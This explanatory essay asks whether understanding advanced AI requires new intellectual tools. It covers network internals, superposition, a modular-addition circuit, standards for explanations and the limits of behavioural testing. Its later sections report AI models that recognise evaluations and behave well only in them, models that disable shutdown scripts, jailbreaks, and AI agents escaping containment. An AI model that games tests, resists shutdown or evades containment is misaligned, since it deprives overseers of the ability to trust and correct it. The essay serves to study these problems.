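# Does understanding advanced AI require new intellectual tools and institutions?

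## The question and how a neural network computes

Large AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output by doing arithmetic with billions of stored numbers. The companies that build them can inspect all of these numbers and record every intermediate result while a system writes a reply, but they still cannot say how the system arrived at most of its replies. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he writes that when a system summarises a financial document, nobody knows, "at a specific or precise level", why it picks certain words over others, or why it sometimes makes a mistake when it is usually right.

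Interpretability is research that explains what happens inside trained AI systems. Some people in the field expect more work of the current kind to close the gap in understanding. A more demanding view is that people will first need new intellectual tools, and may also need new ways of organising the research. These tools could be concepts, notations, theories, instruments or interfaces that let people think what they could not think before, as the microscope did for biologists and calculus did for physicists. Judging between the two views requires knowing roughly what a neural network does.

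### Weights, activations and training

The basic computing unit of a network is a neuron. Neurons sit in layers, and each one takes in numbers from earlier layers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through some simple function. A common choice of function turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest alone. A neuron with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ then has the output

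$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and the constant $b$, which people usually count as a weight, stay the same for every input. The $x$'s and $a$ are activations, which change with each new picture or sentence.

*Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chris Olah, 2023) describes a neuron of this sort in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. It responds to cars by combining an earlier neuron that responds to windows with another that responds to wheels. In an invented example, if both weights are 1 and the constant is −1.2, a picture with clear windows (0.9) and clear wheels (0.8) gives a total of 0.5, and the car neuron fires. The same windows without wheels give −0.3, which the function turns into zero. In the real network, each weight is a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position, because the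 windows have to be above the wheels.

A language model similarly converts text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Besides neurons, it has attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. Olah describes one kind that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next.

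Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data, and a measure of error $L$, for instance how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. The weights begin as random numbers. A training program then works out, for each weight $w$, how a small change in it would change the error, and shifts it slightly in the direction that helps:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

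where $\eta$ is a small step size. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The rule fits on one line and engineers understand it perfectly well. What they lack is an account of where it ends up. The blogger segyges, in *do we understand how neural networks*, describes training as a search: the person who runs it knows what the problem was and knows that the computer found some solution, but has almost no idea what the solution is. A good enough solution to the problem of autocompleting text can write a poem that scans, and nothing in the training rule explains how. Amodei repeats a saying of Olah's, that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the engineer to a gardener who picks the species, the trellis and the sunlight and leaves the exact shape to the plant.

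### A program that never had source code

Olah compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. A programmer usually writes source code, with named variables and separate steps, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. Hardly anyone can read a binary easily, but someone who wants to know what the program does can go back to the source code. Training goes straight from the goal to something like a binary, without producing source code.

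| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Design document | Training objective |
| Source code | None |
| Compiled binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture (the layout of layers and connections) |
| State of the program while it runs | Activations |
| Variables | Neurons, or combinations of neurons, that represent a feature |

Much interpretability research tries to recover a neural network's equivalent of source code. Specialists do this slowly for ordinary software when they don't have a program's source. Olah guesses that any interesting network would be harder to take apart than the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but adds that "very hard" doesn't mean "impossible". Cells are also hard to understand, and biologists don't conclude that understanding them is impossible.

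The comparison assumes that a network's weights can be divided into pieces that make sense to people. A binary comes from source code that a person wrote in such pieces, so the specialist knows there is a readable version to find. Researchers have no such guarantee for a network and have to examine the weights to find out whether they divide this way.

Interpretability researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or, in a language model, the idea of hedging. Olah concedes that the term lacks a rigorous definition. Defining a feature as "a property that people can recognise" would be convenient, but it would make human understanding part of the definition. Olah prefers to define it as a basic unit of the network's own computation, whether or not people have a name for it. The choice matters because,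 under the second definition, a network could be full of features for which no human language has a word.

A circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out one step, such as the neurons that detect windows and wheels and the weights that connect them to the car neuron. Researchers understood the circuit for InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons well enough to write a replacement by hand.

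Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. For years, the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping the features. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with three neurons. The first and second firing together mean "cat", the first and third mean "chair", and the second and third mean "bread".

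Small artificial networks show why overlap can be useful. In one experiment that Olah describes, a network with room for only two dimensions learned to store five features, provided that each occurred rarely. The five features can be drawn as arrows from the centre of a clock face, 72 degrees apart. The reading for a feature is how far the current activations point along its arrow. It is 1 when that feature alone is present and about 0.3, the cosine of 72 degrees, when only a neighbour is, so a threshold between the two values can distinguish these cases. The scheme fails when features coincide. If both neighbours of an absent feature are present, the absent feature has a reading of 0.6, while the two present features have readings of only 0.2 each. Rare features seldom coincide, so the network gains more from the extra storage than it loses to such errors. Overlap makes the network hard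 to interpret one neuron at a time, but how far real networks are in this state has been openly disputed since October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main function.

### The argument

The case for new intellectual tools has three premises and a conclusion. In this argument, "advanced AI" means systems that match or exceed skilled people at demanding intellectual work.

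1. **First premise.** Some purposes require that people understand what advanced AI computes, not only that it passes tests.
2. **Second premise.** Present methods do not give this understanding, and more labour with the same methods will not.
3. **Third premise.** New concepts, mathematics, instruments and forms of organisation can extend human comprehension.

**Conclusion.** Understanding advanced AI requires such advances, and they are worth building.

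The first premise applies only to some purposes. Most people who use a spam filter don't need to know how it works. Amodei puts the most emphasis on deceit. A system disposed to deceive its overseers might behave well whenever they tested it, so its behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. Amodei compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. How they answer may reveal a little, but nobody would rely on it. In mortgage lending, the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions, so they cannot use a model if they cannot explain what it did. Someone who rejects the first premise has to hold that testing, or some other external check, is enough in all such cases.

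The second premise claims that present methods fall short today and, much more boldly, that they would never succeed even with more people and more computers. The first claim is hardly controversial. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and estimates that even a small model may hold a billion or more. But Amodei does not make the second claim, and in the same essay bets "strongly" that interpretability, on its current trajectory, will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years. One can therefore agree with Amodei that the matter is urgent and still reject the second premise.

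It is also hard to say what counts as "the same methods". Anthropic's researchers found their millions of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each remaining number stands for one feature. Amodei describes this as an existing technique from signal processing. It could be called a new tool, because it showed people things they had not been able to see, or ordinary work with a borrowed tool. If every useful refinement counts as a new tool, the second premise is true but rather trivial. It is substantive only if "new" means something like a change in the concepts researchers use or the kind of explanation they seek.

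Most of the support for the third premise comes from history, and few would deny its general form. Algebra, for example, lets people solve problems they couldn't solve without it. But the conclusion also requires that human comprehension can extend to these particular systems, some of which have trillions of weights. Even *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which urges researchers to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, acknowledges that this "might not even be possible".

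The argument depends on all three premises. If no purpose required understanding advanced AI, new tools would be of only academic interest, and if present methods were enough, new ones would be unnecessary. If people could not understand these systems even with new tools, the money would be better spent on keeping powerful systems away from anything important.

### The computation and what comes out of it

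People who say they "don't understand" an AI system may mean that they don't understand the steps the network computes to turn an input into an output. They may instead mean that they don't understand what it has produced, such as a proof, a design, or a prediction about a protein.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model answers "Austin". How the network reaches this answer was unknown until researchers traced it. According to Amodei, they found that the feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. The model could instead have memorised the answer to the whole question as a single fact, and its output would have been the same.

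The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is an example of the second. An unreleased model proved that the equations for the motion of fluids can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning roughly that a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a program that checks that each step of a formal proof follows. So the result is correct, and mathematicians can read every line. But two weeks after publication, they had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper "is not written for humans" and does not explain which parts are important and which are routine.

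That difficulty lies in the proof itself, not in the network's weights or activations. A clearer version of the proof would teach mathematicians about fluids without explaining how the network computed it, and a full map of the network's circuits might not show them why the theorem is true. In some cases, though, one kind of understanding leads to the other. Networks that learn from DNA and protein sequences make good predictions from patterns that biologists do not recognise, and Amodei points to research in which examining the inside of the network helped to show what the patterns were. The three premises are mainly about computation, but proofs and other products bear on the third in particular, since they give people practice in understanding something that a machine found and they did not.

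Events in 2026 have made the question urgent. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, it emerged over the summer that swarms of AI agents from leading firms had escaped containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the firms' knowledge. Critics also complained that the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 seemed to weaken its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, which overseers can read. Some people proposed interpretability as a substitute, but according to Astral Codex Ten, specialists replied that it was not yet good enough.

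## What it means to understand a computation

The first premise requires people to understand what an advanced AI system computes. "Understand" can mean several things, and a person can understand a system in one sense but not the others. They may be able to predict its outputs. They may be able to predict the effect of an intervention, meaning what the system would do if an engineer changed a part inside it. They may know the mechanism, which is the series of steps that lead from input to output. Or they may have a compressed account, a description much shorter than the system itself, from which they can work out how the system behaves, even in cases nobody had considered when the description was written.

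Astronomers who followed Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets for a thousand years without a compressed account of their motion, by stacking circles on circles. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Newton's theory barely improved the predictions, but its single law of gravity also covered falling apples and the tides. The essay compares this history with an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on tens of millions of simulated orbits. The transformer predicted future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to output the forces between the bodies, it produced nonsense, and the law of gravity that fitted its answers changed from one subset of the data to another.

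### Opacity and intelligibility

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave a widely used definition of the lack of understanding in a 2009 article on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for knowing why it produced its result. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements.

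Whether a network is essentially opaque depends largely on which of its elements count as relevant. If they are the individual multiplications, every large language model is essentially opaque to every human being. For a model that uses a hundred billion weights for each word, a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,000 years per word. But people can understand why a heated gas expands without following individual molecules. If the relevant elements are larger parts, such as features and circuits, and these exist, a network is opaque only until somebody finds them.

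For Henk de Regt, also a philosopher of science, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation (Chirimuuta, 2020, *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*). A physicist, for example, knows without calculating that heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside. De Regt and Dennis Dieks would not count an oracle that predicted every observation perfectly as a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how it arrived at its predictions. Whether a theory meets de Regt's criterion also depends on the scientists' abilities, background knowledge and beliefs, so a theory that baffles one generation may be intelligible to the next.

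Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, uses this criterion to argue that models of the brain can now predict well without providing understanding. One of her cases is the motor cortex, which helps control movement. Researchers want to infer a person's intended movement from the activity of neurons there, for instance to steer a robotic arm. For nearly three decades they used a method that gives each neuron a preferred direction and adds up these directions, weighted by how fast each neuron fires. If the "down" neuron fires hard and the "left" neuron fires moderately, the arm goes down and slightly to the left. This method is easy to understand, although it rests on false assumptions, such as that equally many neurons prefer each direction. Artificial neural networks now decode movement faster and more accurately, and cope better when the brain's signals vary from day to day,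 but their builders cannot describe in words how firing relates to movement.

Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in models of vision and expects it to last. Even the exact formula extracted from a trained network would have so many terms that a neuroscientist reading it would get little sense of what happens when one of them changes. Where the brain's own function is complicated, a model simple enough to grasp will be inaccurate.

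Chirimuuta argues that a false model can give more understanding than a truer one, because understanding doesn't require true beliefs: people often understand a complex system through a model that leaves some things out and distorts others. Such a model may be fine for neuroscience, but it is less suited to finding out whether an AI system would deceive its overseers. Deceit might show up only in rare cases, which a simplified model is likely to leave out.

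Chirimuuta argues that the trade-off is permanent, in that the accurate models will always be less intelligible than the simple ones. This doesn't mean they will always be too hard to understand, and on de Regt's view scientists may get better at reading them. Chirimuuta also accepts that elsewhere in science a single model can be both accurate and intelligible.

### A network that adds

Interpretability has at least one such case. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 plus 90 makes 27. The transformer was trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums and learned to do the others almost perfectly.

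There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits to store, so a complete table of the answers would take up about 11 kilobytes. Anyone who has the table can predict what the trained network will output. The rule "add, and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more" does the same in a single line, and the researchers knew it before they started because they had chosen the task. But neither the table nor the rule would help someone predict what happens when they delete a neuron, because a network that had memorised every pair would have the same table.

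The list of weights is a much fuller description than the table of answers, and it leaves out no step of the computation. It contains about 227,000 weights, which at 32 bits each take up about eighty times as much space as the table's 12,769 answers. A person with the list can calculate any output, and can calculate the effect of any intervention by changing a weight and redoing the arithmetic. But the weights look like noise, and a person who has all of them still can't tell which ones matter. The list isn't intelligible by de Regt's criterion, because a person who has it can't predict anything without exact calculation.

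Nanda and colleagues made progress when they noticed that the numbers inside the network repeat at regular intervals as the inputs increase. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. In the part of the network that converts each input into a list of 128 activations, all but six frequencies were nearly absent, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

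Each frequency works like a dial with one hand. On the dial for frequency 14, the hand moves 14/113 of a full turn for each unit. Adding 50 moves it six full turns and another 22/113, and adding 90 moves it eleven full turns and another 17/113. Together they leave the hand at 39/113 of a turn, the same place 27 leaves it. Full turns don't change where the hand points, so the dial subtracts 113 without a separate step. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to an ordinary clock, on which the hour after 12 is 1.

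The network does not store the angle itself. It stores the position of the hand as two coordinates, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi \cdot 14/113$. To get from the coordinates for $a$ and for $b$ to those for $a+b$, one needs an identity that many people learn at school,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and a similar one for the sine. Nanda and colleagues found its traces in the network. When they measured the combination of neuron activations that should equal a multiple of $\cos(w(a+b))$ for frequency 14, they got 44.6 times the first product minus 43.6 times the second. The identity requires the two numbers to be equal, and they nearly are.

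The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer. On a single dial, wrong answers can score almost as high. On the dial for frequency 14, eight steps of 14/113 come to 112/113, almost a full turn. The answers 19 and 35, which are each eight away from 27, therefore both score 0.998. On the dial for frequency 35, eight steps leave the hand pointing nearly the opposite way, and the same two answers score −0.99. The network adds up the scores for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6.

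If this account is right, deleting any one of the five frequencies should harm the network's performance, and deleting anything else should not. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of the five from the network's output made its error much larger, while removing everything else made the error 70 per cent smaller. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using waves of one frequency, and the error rose by 3 per cent while the accuracy stayed the same. Chirimuuta's trade-off doesn't appear here, since the description that people find easier to follow is also accurate, and the parts it leaves out were making the network slightly worse. Presumably the trade-off is absent because addition has a simple structure to find. Nobody knows how much of what a language model does has a similarly simple structure.

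The account also helped explain grokking, though it wasn't designed to. In grokking, a network of this kind first memorises its training sums and does badly on all others, then suddenly gets the others right after around 10,000 passes through the data. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which waves to look for, they could measure how far the circuit had developed at each point in training. It grew gradually from about the 1,400th pass to the 9,400th, which the outputs alone wouldn't have shown, because performance on new sums stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

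| Description | Predicts outputs | Predicts effects of interventions | Gives the mechanism | Carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 12,769 answers | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Add, and subtract 113 if you need to" | Yes | No | No | To other sums, but not to how networks do them |
| List of 227,000 weights | By calculation | By repeating the calculation | Every step, with no sign of which ones matter | No |
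| Account in terms of waves (2023) | Yes | Often without calculation | Most of it | To other moduli, and to the course of training |

### Corrections to the account

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the 2023 account by Nanda and colleagues described the waves that go into the neurons and the waves that come out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Nanda and colleagues had confirmed the match by running the network on every possible input. Yip and colleagues judge an explanation by how little computation it takes to verify it for all inputs, so they regard this as no understanding at all of what the neurons do.

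They examined the neurons in a related network, which adds modulo 59 using the algorithm that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had named "pizza". This algorithm adds the two hands instead of their angles. Adding the hands as arrows gives an arrow that points halfway between them, and doubling its angle gives the angle for $a+b$. (Hands that point in opposite directions cancel out, and the network has extra waves at twice the frequency to make up for this.) The neurons do the doubling. Yip and colleagues showed that each neuron in effect computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles together approximate an integral whose value is a multiple of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, much as students estimate areas at the start of a calculus course. The finding held in another 150 networks.

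Zhong and colleagues thought that some networks use the pizza and others use the "clock", their name for the account by Nanda and colleagues. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of networks trained to add modulo 59. They also examined one of the original clock networks and found that it, too, begins by adding the arrows. They conclude that the clock circuit as Zhong and colleagues described it is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

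Much of the 2023 account still holds. The network does use a few waves, and its final scores do have the form $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The correction is to the middle step, where the waves for $a$ and $b$ become the wave for $a+b$. The account was wrong about this step even though it had passed every intervention test that Nanda and colleagues ran. Deleting a frequency shows whether the network needs it, but can't distinguish between two ways of combining it with others. People can therefore predict the effects of many interventions and still be wrong about the mechanism.

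*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why training leads to waves in two-layer networks, which they trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron starts with random weights, which amount to a mixture of all the frequencies. He and colleagues prove that the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned grows much faster than the rest, until it is the only one left in the neuron. A single neuron then gives a rather noisy signal, but the neurons are spread evenly around the dial, so most of the noise cancels out when the network adds up their signals.

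The account carries over only partly to other networks. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes, ordinary Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. To explain networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list, researchers used a more general branch of mathematics that represents each reordering as a grid of numbers. The account fits language models less well. They represent months on a circle with 12 positions and weekdays on one with 7, so researchers expected them to use these circles, as the small network would suggest, for questions such as which month comes five months after October. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), they use general machinery for decimal addition instead.

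### Criteria for an explanation

Since a plausible account can turn out to be wrong or incomplete, the field needs some way to judge explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a definition. (Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for mechanisms inside networks.) They call an explanation valid if it meets four conditions:

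- It is about the network itself, and not about a larger system built around it, such as a chatbot with a search tool.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It gives a chain of causes that runs from input to output without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out false.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithful explanation. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network. An explanatorily faithful one also matches the network's activations at each layer. The criteria give a sensible result for the table of 12,769 answers, which is behaviourally faithful to the adding network but fails as an explanation because nothing inside the network corresponds to it.

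The four conditions do less well with the list of weights. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider what they call the straightforward explanation of an output, a complete record of the arithmetic that produced it. This record meets all four conditions, and it is as faithful as an explanation can be, since it *is* the network's activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that it's not a good explanation, because it is as complicated as the network and doesn't help explain any other case. The 2023 account of the adding network taught people a great deal, but it had a gap at the neurons, so on a strict reading it was not valid. It might deserve partial credit, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi's scoring guide gives to explanations that cover only part of a network. Even so, fully meeting the four conditions is neither necessary nor sufficient for a description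 to give people much understanding.

For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a list of virtues for comparing valid explanations. The three they consider most important are simplicity, success in predicting new observations, and being hard to vary, which means that changing an explanation's details to fit inconvenient evidence makes it worse. Such criteria are needed because two groups of researchers produced contradictory explanations of the same network, which combines permutations, and both explanations seemed valid.

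Simplicity is the hardest of these to define, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the field has no agreed measure of it. One measure they discuss is $|E|_B$, the number of bits it takes to write down an explanation $E$ for someone who already has the background theory $B$. "The network turns each number into positions on five dials and adds the angles" is a short explanation for a reader who knows what a cosine is. A reader who doesn't would first need several chapters of a textbook, and might find the table of answers simpler, even though the network's weights are the same for both readers. Once people have learned the trigonometry, they can use it again for the next network, and for tides and sound waves. This is one fairly precise sense in which an intellectual tool can extend what people are able to understand, as the third premise claims.

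The tool in this case was old. Ptolemy used an equivalent of the identity to calculate astronomical tables in the second century, and Joseph Fourier published his work on waves in 1822. Nanda and colleagues had to recognise this mathematics in the weights but did not have to invent it, so their success is no evidence for the second premise, that present methods will prove inadequate. It doesn't show that present methods will be enough either, because the network was tiny and did one task, which the researchers had chosen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true.

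## Whether testing and checking can replace understanding

Someone who only wanted sums from the adding network could have checked its answers and ignored the waves. The first premise is that checking is not enough for some purposes, but many philosophers, engineers and scientists think it can give people most of what they want from understanding.

### Trust without a mechanism

Medicine provides the most familiar case. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for decades before John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Most people would agree that those doctors had good reason to trust it, since they had seen it work in many patients.

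The philosophical view called reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this view to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán has since extended it to AI. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes a definition by Durán and Jongsma, under which researchers may believe an AI system's results if its algorithm "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results".

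Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, would decide whether to trust an algorithm by asking whether people built and maintained it in ways that make its results trustworthy. The contrasting view is that people must look inside an algorithm before they can trust it. For example, a system called BenevolentAI picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. On the contrasting view, one could justify believing this result by tracing the route through the system's graph of diseases, genes and drugs, which shows that baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells.

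Durán defines reliability as a propensity, meaning that the algorithm would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. Nobody can observe those cases, so reliability is more than a good track record, and Durán looks for indirect signs of it. Some are technical, such as low error rates on new data. Others concern how well the system fits the science of its subject, and whether other researchers have replicated and criticised its results. People trust microscopes on similar grounds, because the makers relied on the laws of optics and trained users can confirm what their colleagues see.

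The fit with science matters because high accuracy can be misleading. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, it did no better than guessing, which suggested that the first result was not due to chance. Durán still considers the network unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang used no research on either.

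The missing knowledge here is about crime, and a reliabilist can demand it without asking anyone to understand the network. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan similarly argues that the obstacle to scientific understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent, rather than opacity. Looking inside the network could still help. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that defenders of explanation methods could use them to argue that the network had ignored the scientifically relevant aspects of the photographs.

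Some physicists are also content with external checks. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, reports that David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, ranks reproducibility above interpretability. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel thinks that even if AI systems someday carry out whole research projects, people could verify the results by repeating the calculations and testing the predictions. This position is most convincing where people can check an output on its own. A proof checker, for example, verifies a formal proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it.

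### Simple methods that work

Neel Nanda, who led the 2023 research on the adding network, now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said the result had encouraged the hope of understanding everything important inside a model, but that this hope "hasn't really panned out".

In late 2025 the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which argues that safety doesn't require a nearly complete account of a network. It recommends that researchers choose a task where they can measure success and learn something about making future systems safe. It also recommends that they start with the simplest methods and develop new ones only when those fail.

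One cheap method is the linear probe, which reads a single fact off the activations. Researchers might record a model's activations on many harmful and harmless requests, and use ordinary statistics to find numbers $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and $c$ that make the score

$$s = v_1a_1 + \dots + v_na_n + c$$

positive for the harmful requests and negative for the others. Nobody needs to know how the model computed the activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, or what it does with them next.

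Nanda's team tested probes on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The model often complied, but its earlier layers still represented the request as harmful, so a probe on those layers could catch it. In one experiment the probe's success rate was 99.9 per cent. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people would probably be too impressed by this, and that attackers had not yet had much chance to try to defeat such probes.

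The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as long lists of possible features. They expected a probe built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the autoencoders perform worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

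The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both carry out, rather than driven by self-preservation. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. But Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

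A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have chosen Newton's or Darwin's research for its expected benefits, least of all for benefits within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The post supports having some researchers continue basic science and doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed. The disagreement is mainly over how to obtain better methods. Someone could agree with the first commenter about Newton and still think that many safety tasks need only a probe.

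### Where a track record runs out

A little arithmetic shows how much a clean record is worth. If a system fails in a fraction $p$ of the situations in which people use it, the chance that it passes $n$ tests drawn at random from those situations is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The chance that a system passes all $n$ tests drops below 5 per cent once its probability of failure per use, $p$, is greater than about $3/n$. After 3,000 tests without a failure, one can therefore be fairly confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. To be as confident that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

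That is enough assurance for a spelling checker, but with other systems a rare failure can matter more than all the successes. Paul Humphreys makes this objection to reliabilism with the example of a facial-recognition system that is nearly always right but then identifies an innocent person as a criminal. Durán accepts that reliable algorithms make mistakes. But if a system has access to a company's computers, one act of sabotage could be the failure that people most needed to rule out.

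The arithmetic also depends on the tests resembling real use. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in hospitals in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that models often do extremely well in training and then fail because conditions have changed, or because they relied on some accidental feature of the data. A larger training set doesn't remove the problem, because a system that works on all its training data may still fail elsewhere, as *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues.

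The system can also change. *Update Opacity* (2026) discusses cases in which a new version gives a different answer to the same question and the user can't tell why. A hospital that tested the old version doesn't know how much of the old record still applies. It can run the tests again, but it would help to know what the developers' changes affected.

A harder problem arises when a system can distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, Anthropic ran its standard tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers don't intend) on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found a rate of 0 per cent. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because they could only measure how the model behaves when it detects a test.

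Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by changing the activations. They recorded the activations for a prompt that described a test and for one that described a real user, and subtracted the second set from the first. The difference is called a steering vector, $v$. While the model ran, they replaced its activations $a$ with

$$a - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

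Clinical trials have a similar problem because patients often feel better just from knowing they are taking a drug. Researchers therefore give some patients a dummy pill and don't tell any patient which pill they received. The equivalent for AI would be a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes such tests as very hard to make, partly because the model can recognise text written by other language models, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce the tests.

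The Sonnet case is the pragmatic programme's leading example, and it supports both sides. The researchers needed access to the model's internals to discover that behavioural tests alone had given the wrong answer, but they understood very little about those internals. One pair of prompts was enough, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite the work put into them.

It is less clear how far to trust the 8 per cent figure. If the steering vector contained something related to bad behaviour as well as to tests, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour the researchers measured. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it an important possibility to check. A proper check requires finding out what the vector represents and what the model does with it. Replacing a misleading test result with a trustworthy one therefore takes more understanding than showing that it is misleading,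 which a rough intervention can do.

Nanda doesn't expect this to lead to a guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. A guarantee would require understanding so much of the model that the remainder was too small to contain any deception, and Nanda no longer thinks interpretability will get that far. Nanda doesn't think anything else can provide such a guarantee either, and compares it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. On this view, people who use advanced AI will have to combine several imperfect kinds of evidence and accept some risk.

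### Knowing what to test

Testing also depends on someone thinking of the right tests. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses because of software faults that its makers' testing had missed. One fault appeared only when an operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly. Testers who worked slowly could have repeated the procedure for years without finding it, but an engineer who understood how the program handled corrections would have had a reason to try making them quickly.

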